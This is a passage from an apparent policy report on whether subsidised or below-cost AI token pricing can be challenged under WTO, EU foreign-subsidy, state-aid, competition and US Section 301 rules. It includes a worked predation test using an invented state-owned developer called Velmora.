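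The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on subsidies also lets one government bring a case against another. It bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods instead of imported ones. Members can challenge other specific subsidies that harm their interests. The electricity discounts in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia could be open to challenge because data centres using foreign chips did not qualify, according to a Financial Times report from November 2025. But China could comply without raising electricity prices by extending the discounts to those data centres.

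### Why tokens mostly escape

A customer in Paris who buys tokens from a company in Hangzhou is importing a service. The WTO's services agreement doesn't provide for anti-dumping or countervailing duties. A government that thinks a foreign subsidy is hurting its service companies can ask for talks, and the other government has to give the request "sympathetic consideration". Members promised in the 1990s to negotiate rules on service subsidies but have not agreed on any. In sectors where a country has promised foreign companies equal treatment, it may have to offer its subsidies to those operating there, but that doesn't help competitors operating elsewhere.

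A disk containing model weights is a good, but governments have never settled whether the same file is a good when downloaded. Customs officers also don't see the download. WTO members first agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and in 2024 they renewed that promise for up to two more years.

Even if anti-dumping law covered tokens, a developer that charged the same price at home and abroad would pass the basic comparison of export and home prices. Investigators can disregard home prices that stay below cost and calculate a normal value from costs instead, but they would then have to measure the cost of a token, which is difficult.

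Chips and servers are goods, so governments can impose duties on them. Such duties protect chipmakers but raise costs for companies that run models. If hardware makes up 60% of the cost of a token, a 20% duty on hardware raises that cost by 12%.

### The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation

The European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2022/2560* in 2022 to fill the gap for services and investments, and it has applied since July 2023. The European Commission must first show that a subsidy exists and distorts the market. It can then weigh the subsidy's benefits against the distortion and impose a remedy.

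A foreign subsidy is a financial contribution from a non-EU government that benefits a company doing business in the EU and is limited to certain companies or industries. The contribution can be capital, a loan, a guarantee, a tax exemption or a supply of goods or services, and it can come from any level of government. Virginia's tax exemption for data centres and a discount from a Chinese computing centre could therefore both count. A company benefits if it could not have got the same terms on the market, so the 7-yuan rent would be a subsidy if private centres charged 10. The state investors' stakes in DeepSeek probably wouldn't be, since Tencent and other private companies invested alongside them.

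A subsidy distorts the market if it is liable to improve the company's position in the EU and, by doing so, actually or potentially harms competition there. The Commission doesn't have to show dominance, a price below cost or a plan to exclude rivals. Subsidies of up to €4 million over three years are presumed unlikely to distort the market. A large developer that processes 10 trillion tokens a day with a subsidy of 0.3 yuan per million tokens would pass that limit in about 11 days.

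Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of certain provisions of Regulation (EU) 2022/2560* (2026), money for research outside the EU can fall under the rules if the resulting technology can be used to provide services inside it. That could include training a model in China. The Commission thinks a subsidy that lowers variable costs is more likely to reduce prices than a one-off payment, but it accepts that a capital injection can finance selling at a loss. A company with little business in the EU and no real prospect of expanding there is less likely to cause a distortion.

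The Commission may weigh a subsidy's harm against its benefits to the subsidised activity in the EU and to wider goals such as research. A developer could argue that its cheap tokens help European laboratories. In the Commission's review of the law, published in July 2026, companies complained that there were still no examples of how the Commission would apply this balancing test.

**Remedies.** The company can offer commitments, or the Commission can impose measures. It can make the company repay the subsidy with interest, reduce its presence in the market, license its technology on fair terms or publish its research results. If the company is state-owned, the state can return the repaid money to it, so the Commission has to consider the risk of circumvention before it accepts an offer to repay.

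Companies must notify the Commission of large mergers and bids for large public contracts if they have received enough foreign state money. A contract generally has to be worth at least €250 million to count as large, and few purchases of AI services are likely to reach that value. Everyday sales of tokens would come under a third procedure, in which the Commission opens an investigation on its own initiative.

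The European Commission's *Report on the implementation and enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2022/2560* (2026) lists two such investigations that had reached the in-depth stage, into the scanner maker Nuctech and the wind turbine maker Goldwind, both Chinese. None of the cases it describes concerns an AI model or a cloud service. (The Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in 2025, but under the Digital Markets Act, a law on large platforms that has nothing to do with subsidies.)

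The Nuctech case is the closest precedent for cheap AI services. According to the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026), there were signs that subsidies had let the company offer prices and conditions its competitors couldn't match. The Commission ordered inspections in April 2024 and opened an in-depth investigation in December 2025. If that investigation takes the 18 months the law aims for, the case will have taken more than three years.

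The Emirati telecoms company e& and Abu Dhabi's national oil company both agreed to give up unlimited state guarantees so they could complete European acquisitions. The law lists such guarantees among the subsidies most likely to distort competition. An AI company with a similar guarantee could expect the same demand if it bought a large European rival.

### Support from European governments

The EU is stricter about subsidies from its own members than about foreign ones. A member's state aid is illegal unless the Commission approves it or an exemption covers it, whereas foreign subsidies are generally allowed unless they distort the market. State aid is an advantage that a member state gives selected companies from public funds and that could distort competition and affect trade between members. If a government grants aid without the required approval, the Commission can order the company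 to pay it back.

A government can still invest on the terms a private investor would accept. If Bpifrance bought shares in Mistral at the same time and price as private funds, and took the same risk, the purchase would normally not count as state aid.

The Commission approves a lot of aid. In 2025 it allowed five countries to give ten companies up to €403 million for new medical devices, including some that use AI. State aid control therefore restricts how governments support AI companies more than it stops them from doing so.

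Competitive neutrality is the wider principle that state-owned and private companies should compete under the same rules. It covers taxes, borrowing and public contracts as well as competition law. For a state-owned telecoms company that sells AI services, it could mean keeping separate accounts for the AI business and charging it market rates for computing, much like the separation Deutsche Post had to accept.

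Many countries do not treat state-owned and private companies equally under competition law. In a 2014 survey cited by the OECD, 34% of the jurisdictions that replied exempted state-owned companies with public service duties. Equal treatment may also require different evidence. The OECD suggests that a predatory pricing case against a state-owned company might not need proof that the company could recoup its losses.

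### American measures

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 gives the US Trade Representative (USTR) much broader powers than WTO rules do. The USTR can act without calculating a subsidy if it finds that a foreign government's practices are unreasonable and burden American commerce. *Opening Statement by Ambassador Greer Before the Senate Finance Committee* lists fees on services among the possible responses, along with tariffs and quotas on goods. A fee on tokens from Chinese AI services is therefore legally conceivable.

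In December 2025 the USTR concluded that China's drive to dominate the chip industry met this test. Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors* (2025) explains that the investigation covered older types of chips, used in products such as cars and medical devices, and that the USTR set the additional tariff at 0% until June 2027. The new tariff will be added to an existing 50% tariff, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026).

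A WTO panel ruled in 2020 that earlier Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had stopped functioning the year before, so the ruling never took effect.

In July 2026 Greer said he was looking closely at how China was spreading its models, according to OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that month that he supported open-source models but threatened to sanction developers that had stolen American technology. A day later he threatened to put companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, over "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks", as quoted in Trivium China's *US and China to clash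 over Chinese open models* (2026).

Copying and subsidy are separate accusations that need separate evidence, though either could help explain a low price. A developer could have trained its model on Claude's answers without any state money, or received heavy subsidies and done all its own research. An investigator would look for suspicious accounts and huge numbers of automated requests to prove copying, but would need rental contracts, grants and loan terms to prove a subsidy.

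The remedies differ too. A fee on tokens could offset a subsidy, while Entity List restrictions would make it harder for the developer to get chips. This could even raise the developer's prices by making its computing scarcer.

Two American measures followed in November 2026. The rule on chips in overseas data centres limits Chinese companies' access to computing whether or not they have copied anything or received subsidies. USTR (2026) found 14 economies' practices on excess capacity unreasonable and proposed action against them, but those findings concern manufacturing. According to CSIS's *Section 301 Tariffs and China*, the broad Section 301 tariffs of July 2026 on 60 trading partners were based on forced labour.

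### Whether to act

Supporters of action worry most about dependence. Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the commerce secretary in July with concerns about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. The worry has some basis, since Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its best models. The danger is greatest for companies that buy tokens directly from a Chinese developer, because they could lose access, while companies that have already downloaded a model's weights can keep using them.

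The other main argument is lost capacity. The European Commission warns that a subsidised seller can take sales and profits from its rivals, so that they invest less or leave the market. A research team that has broken up may not re-form even if prices later rise.

Opponents point to the cost for users. Chinese models account for nearly 60% of the tokens that American companies use on OpenRouter, according to OODA Loop, which argues that restrictions would be hard to impose without disrupting those companies. The share is probably much lower among companies that buy directly from developers. But a company that spends $1 million a month on Chinese tokens would pay another $300,000 a month if the government added a 30% fee and the seller passed it on.

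A fee that only offset the known subsidies, such as the city vouchers, would be tiny. Unless investigators found large discounts on computing, a 30% fee would mostly penalize companies for being efficient and accepting thin margins.

Retaliation is another risk. China's commerce ministry called the threatened sanctions "AI hegemony" and promised to take all necessary measures to protect its interests, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). Caixin's *Business Brief (July 28)* (2026) reports that the promise applies if the American actions cause Chinese companies substantive harm.

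Trade measures can also protect inefficient companies. Brink Lindsey and Dan Ikenson of the Cato Institute argued in *Antidumping Exposed* (2003) that anti-dumping investigations often punish ordinary competition. The law firm A&O Shearman complains in *Marking its own homework, or a genuine attempt to reform?* that the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation places a disproportionate burden on deals that raise no plausible concern about subsidies. By the end of May 2026, companies had notified 273 mergers under the regulation, and the European Commission had opened in-depth investigations into three. The Commission plans to simplify the procedure, with final changes expected in 2027, according to MLex's *Foreign Subsidies Regulation review prompts targeted simplification in EU* (2026).

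The case for acting against a subsidy is strongest when the subsidy is large, documented and likely to leave buyers with one supplier. No public evidence yet shows that a subsidy for an AI service meets all three conditions.

### A free model trained with state money

Suppose a Chinese developer receives €100 million of free computing from a state-owned centre, trains a model and lets anyone download and sell it. European hosts sell the model's output for €1 per million tokens, which covers their costs. A European developer has the same serving costs but paid €100 million to train its model. If it expects to sell 200 trillion tokens, it must charge another 50 cents per million to recover that money, so it can't match the hosts' price.

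| Tool | How it would apply |
|---|---|
| Anti-dumping duty | A download may not be a good, and the model is free both at home and abroad |
| Countervailing duty | There is a subsidy, but no shipment on which to charge the duty |
| WTO services agreement | The EU could ask China for talks |
| Foreign Subsidies Regulation | The computing could count as a subsidy if the developer does business in the EU |
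| EU state aid rules | They don't apply, because no EU government paid |
| Section 301 | The US could object to China's policy, but a percentage fee on a free download is zero |

The Foreign Subsidies Regulation comes closest to applying. If the developer also sells tokens to European customers or charges hosts for a licence, it does business in the EU. If it only publishes the weights, the Commission might struggle to show that it does business there. The European hosts do business in the EU, but they pay for their own chips to run the model. The Commission would have to argue that the developer's subsidy reached them through the free weights.

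Finding a remedy would be even harder. The developer could repay the €100 million, but thousands of copies of the model would remain in use. Two of the law's remedies are licensing technology on fair terms and publishing research results, which the developer has more or less done already.

European rules have even encouraged this kind of release. The EU's exemption for research aid has let member states pay a larger share of a project's costs if the results are widely available, including as free or open-source software. A European government that wanted to keep the local developer in business could use such aid to help pay for its next model. Taxpayers would fund this aid, and the hosts' customers would still pay €1.

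## How to test an AI price for predation

An investigator can test a suspect price in seven steps. Any of the first six can end the inquiry, so few prices should need all seven.

| Step | What to find out | What ends the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Product and period | What customers are buying, and how long the price has lasted | Rivals' customers wouldn't accept the product as a substitute |
| 2. Effective price | What customers pay after credits, free use and bundles | The low price disappears once everything is counted |
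| 3. Cost | The lowest and highest plausible cost, with and without training | The price is above the highest plausible full cost |
| 4. Market power | Shares, rivals' capacity, and how easily customers can switch | EU: no dominance. US: no realistic chance of a monopoly |
| 5. Exclusion | Whether the price could remove or weaken rivals, and whether the company planned that | EU: the price covers average variable cost (AVC) and there is no sign of a plan. US: no realistic prospect of recoupment |
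| 6. Innocent explanations | Whether the price would be worth charging if every rival stayed | It would |
| 7. State support | Who covers the losses or lowers the costs | Nothing, but the case may belong under subsidy rules |

Market power is often easier to check than cost, so it can be checked first. India's competition authority dismissed the complaint against Reliance Jio without examining its costs.

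Velmora, an invented developer owned by a foreign government, can serve as a test case. It sells tokens to businesses in Europe and the United States. It rents servers for $20 an hour, keeps them 40% busy and expects to sell 200 trillion tokens over ten months from a model that cost $300 million to train. Velmora charges $1 per million tokens, but as calculated earlier, serving them costs $1.39, and the full cost including training is $2.89.

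### The product and the effective price

Identifying the product requires more than the model's name. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) treats an API purchase as a dated contract whose terms include the model requested, the model actually used, the amount of reasoning, the output limit and the price schedule.

Small differences in these terms can change the bill. Moon gave Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. A call cost 8.0 cents on average with reasoning effort set to high and 7.0 cents with the setting left out, even though high was the documented default. The true gap could be from 0.2 to 2.0 cents. An investigator comparing prices before and after a cut should therefore keep every setting the same.

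The comparison also needs a stable unit, and tokens are a poor one because developers divide text differently. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that Qwen-3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, turned the same prompts into about twice as many input tokens as GPT models did. At that ratio, reading a document with Qwen at $1 per million tokens would cost about as much as reading it with a GPT model at $2. Answer length also varies. In research that Moon cites, the model with the lower list price cost more to use in about a third of 336 comparisons. The price of a completed task is a better basis for comparing sellers, but a seller's own tokens are adequate for comparing its price with its own cost.

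Velmora's model does the same business tasks about as well as its rivals' models, so the inquiry continues. If it could only sort emails while its rivals sold coding agents, its price would not threaten them.

Price lists omit much of what determines a bill. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives output prices for 24 September 2026, such as $60 per million tokens for OpenAI's o1 and $8 for its successor o3. The list excludes input tokens, tool fees, and discounts for cached text and batch processing. The effective price is

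(payments − credits − normal price of anything else in the bundle) ÷ all tokens supplied, including free ones

Velmora's list price is $1.25 per million tokens. A typical customer pays $125 for 100 million tokens, gets $15 back in credits and uses another 10 million tokens free. The effective price is therefore $110 for 110 million tokens, or $1 per million. If a seller's own records are missing or unreliable, the European Commission can use customers' records of the prices and discounts they received.

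### Price changes that don't appear on the price list

A seller can raise its effective price without changing the list price. Anthropic kept the old prices for Claude Opus 4.7 but changed how the model divides text into tokens. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the same input could become up to 1.35 times as many tokens. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* (Summerville) compared over a million requests from customers who had switched from the previous version. For prompts above 2,000 tokens, costs rose by 12 to 27%. Shorter prompts cost slightly less because the new model answered them more briefly.

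Longer answers also raise the bill. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 third-party services that sold access to GPT models. They sent each service 20 questions twice, once as written and once with added text encouraging a longer answer. If a service already pads its answers, the added text should make much less difference. Seven of the 15 showed this pattern, but Chen and colleagues don't treat it as proof of padding, because they couldn't see how the services worked.

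A malfunction can also produce extra tokens. In one comparison in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), Grok 4.20 produced 870,000 output tokens with reasoning off and 48,000 with it on, probably because of a malfunction.

A seller can also cut its costs by supplying a smaller model under the same name. This is hard to detect because customers usually see only the model's answers (Cai, Shi and colleagues, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025). *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that takes 200 requests and less than 16 cents in fees. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But under ordinary settings it almost never detected one substitute, an older release of the same model. It also works only for open-weight models, because the auditor has to run the genuine model for comparison.

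*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten companies that resell access to many developers' models. Eight charged exactly what their published rates implied for GPT-4o, while one charged 7.6% too much and another 62.8%. At one reseller, 13% of the answers to GPT-5 requests resembled GPT-5's, compared with 97% from the official service. A reseller could also overstate the number of tokens in an answer, and *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a statistical test for that. Most of this evidence concerns resellers, so it shows little about how the large developers behave.

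Hidden changes can mislead a predation inquiry in either direction. A company could recoup its losses through longer answers while its list price stayed the same, or a price that looks below cost might not be. If Velmora secretly sent 40% of its requests to a small model that costs 30 cents per million tokens to serve, its average serving cost would be 95 cents. Its $1 price would cover that cost, though customers could complain of deception.

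### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders can estimate Velmora's serving cost from server rents, the model's speed and other hosts' prices, but they don't know how busy its servers are. Within UBS's estimated range for the industry, Velmora's serving cost could be $1.39 or $0.79, so public evidence can't show whether its $1 price covers that cost.

Outsiders can be more confident that the price is below full cost. Even if every server ran at full capacity and Velmora sold 500 trillion tokens, serving and training together would cost about $1.16 per million tokens.

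| Subject | What outsiders can see | What only an authority can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Price | List prices, their own bills, tests of answer quality | Private discounts and credits for each customer |
| Serving cost | Chip rents, other hosts' prices, company filings | Use rates, cloud contracts, tokens sold by model |
| Spare capacity | Outages, rate limits, closed sign-ups | Server logs, orders for new servers |
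| Purpose | The timing of cuts, public statements | Board papers, forecasts, messages to investors |
| State support | Share registers, announced grants | Rents at state computing centres, loan and subsidy terms |

Outages and rate limits are usually evidence against predation, because they suggest that a company lacks the capacity to serve its rivals' customers at busy hours. It may still have idle servers at night.

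Because Velmora charges so little, its share of revenue is smaller than its share of tokens. The Commission can use whichever measure best reflects market power, so low prices wouldn't by themselves protect Velmora from a finding of dominance.

### Signs of exclusion

Targeted discounts helped prove the case against Qualcomm, but some targeting is normal, so it is more useful to compare the discounts offered to similar customers of different rivals. If Velmora offers half price to customers of its weakest rival and no discount to similar customers of Google, a general wish to grow doesn't explain the difference. The difference could still be innocent, because the weakest rival's customers may be the most willing to switch.

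Timing is weaker evidence, because launches and funding rounds are so frequent in this industry. Suppose Velmora's rivals have 12 of these events a year between them, spread evenly. Nearly half of all dates would fall within a week of one, so nearly half of Velmora's price cuts would look well timed by chance.

A price cut is more suspicious when a rival is raising money than when it is launching a model. A better model from a rival lowers what customers will pay for Velmora's, so any seller in that position might have to cut its price. A rival's fundraising doesn't change what customers will pay, but a price war could frighten the rival's investors. Internal papers may show when and why Velmora's managers chose the date of the cut.

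Building capacity only to serve loss-making sales is costly and hard to explain as a routine promotion. If Velmora's managers ordered 1,000 extra servers for the price cut and expected never to recover the rent on them, that rent would count towards average avoidable cost (AAC). But servers ordered during a boom can arrive in a slump, so an investigator needs the forecast from the time of the order.

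A price rise after a rival closes can be a sign of recoupment, but it can also result from higher chip rents or demand. An investigator should check whether other sellers raised their prices too, and whether the company's margin grew as well as its price.

A company's pricing may be predatory even if it never raises its price, since falling costs can widen its margin at a constant price. The Commission treats a rival's exit or failed entry as possible evidence that conduct can exclude competitors, but the absence of both doesn't by itself prove that it can't.

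Several signs of predation are less convincing together if they have the same cause. For example, a rival's excellent new model could lead Velmora to cut its prices that week and offer special terms to the customers most likely to leave. An investigator who counted the timing and the targeting as independent evidence would overstate the case for predation.

### Innocent explanations and state money

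A steep price cut may be a response to a cheaper competitor. Du found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, went from costing 83 times as much per token as ordinary models to about half as much within two quarters. Du attributes the change to DeepSeek's R1. A steep cut could also result from better software, idle servers, an ageing model or an offer meant to win customers who will stay.

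The test described earlier is whether the price would have been worth charging if every rival had been certain to stay. Suppose an authority obtains a Velmora board paper that compares prices of $1 and $2. If every rival stays, the managers expect the $1 price to earn $100 million less than the $2 price over three years. If the smallest rival closes, they expect it to earn $50 million more. The $1 price is worth charging only if that rival closes, so it is predatory in the economic sense.

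A different board paper might show that the managers accepted the loss because their ministry rewards them for revenue. The price would then be below cost but not predatory in that sense, although a dominant company that charged it would normally still break European law.

Velmora rents its servers from a state-owned computing centre, and private centres charge $30 an hour for the same machines. At the private rate, its serving cost would be $2.08 per million tokens instead of $1.39. The state is therefore contributing the 69-cent difference, or about $14 million a month. A cost test wouldn't normally include that support, but the European Commission could investigate it under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation.

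### The verdict on Velmora

The result depends on Velmora's market share and on how busy its servers are. At 80% use, the serving cost falls to about $0.69, which the $1 price covers.

| Market share and server use | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, servers 40% busy | Lawful, with no realistic chance of a monopoly | Not an abuse, because Velmora isn't dominant |
| 60%, servers 40% busy | Below AVC, but unlawful only if recoupment is likely | Predatory without proof of a plan |
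| 15%, servers 80% busy | Lawful | Not an abuse |
| 60%, servers 80% busy | Lawful if the court uses AVC | Predatory only if part of a plan |

Because Velmora has a 15% share, neither law would stop it, even if the authorities had the board paper about its smallest rival. European law could apply differently if Velmora were dominant in a closely linked market.

With a 60% share and servers 40% busy, Velmora would probably lose in Europe and win in the United States. It loses about $78 million on serving customers over the ten months. If the competitive price is $2.89 and the rival's exit lets Velmora charge 40 cents more, it would recover the loss in about ten months at 20 trillion tokens a month, ignoring interest. The plaintiff would have to show that nobody could undercut the higher price for that long, which is difficult while other hosts can sell open models. The American claim would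 also fail if Velmora's owner meant to keep the price at $1 forever.

With servers 80% busy, $1 is still below full cost. If Velmora sells twice as many tokens from the same servers, training adds 75 cents and the full cost is $1.44. If it sells the same amount from half as many servers, the full cost is $2.19. Either way, a European decision would depend on evidence of a plan, which the board paper could provide. An American court using AVC would dismiss the claim. At the private rent of $30 an hour, serving would cost $1.04 even at 80% use, so the $1 price covers the serving cost only because of the state's low rent.

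If Velmora's managers had good reason to expect 80% use but a rival's launch left them with 40%, a fair test would still apply the lower cost, calculated at 80% use.

Velmora could also break European law through a margin squeeze, in which a company sells rivals an input at a price that leaves them unable to compete with its own product. Suppose Velmora also rents computing to other AI companies at a price equivalent to $1.39 per million tokens while selling its own tokens for $1. An equally efficient company that depended on that computing would lose money on every sale at Velmora's price. Velmora would have to be dominant in renting out computing, but it could break the law even with only 15% of the token market.

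### Mistakes, and disclosure that would prevent some of them

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if predation is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 steep price cuts are predatory. A test based on public evidence that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag four predatory cuts and nine or ten innocent ones. A flag from such a test can justify asking a company for its records, but not fining it.

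Investigators are likely to find predation where there is none if they assume that busy servers are idle, or assign the whole cost of training a large model to a small one. They are likely to miss predation if they treat subsidised rents as market rents, or average a targeted discount with full-price sales.

Both kinds of error cost buyers money. If the Commission wrongly made Velmora charge $1.39, buyers would pay about $8 million more a month for 20 trillion tokens. They would pay about the same amount extra if the Commission wrongly cleared the price and Velmora later charged 40 cents above the competitive level. The harm from a wrongful ban is certain and immediate, while the harm from a wrongful clearance depends on new rivals staying away but could last for years and slow the improvement of models.

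Better records would make the effective price easier to work out. Developers could publish a dated list of changes to their models, default settings and methods of counting tokens. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, propose signed records that let an auditor match each call with its charge. This would catch a bill that counts one call twice and leaves out another, even if the total looks right. In tests on five models, the system ran at 94 to 107% of its normal speed with signed records. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that can prove which model is running, though sellers would have to adopt it.

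None of these records would reveal costs. The procurement auction designed by Rontogiannis and colleagues might, because sellers normally do best by bidding what they estimate it costs them to serve a customer, though a company with state money could still bid below its estimate.

The most useful disclosures from Velmora would be its server use, the number of tokens it sells for each model and the rent it pays to the state-owned centre. State computing centres could publish their rents and full costs without revealing much about any one customer. Publishing every developer's rate of server use is riskier, because companies that know each other's costs can more easily keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Developers could instead report those figures confidentially to competition authorities.
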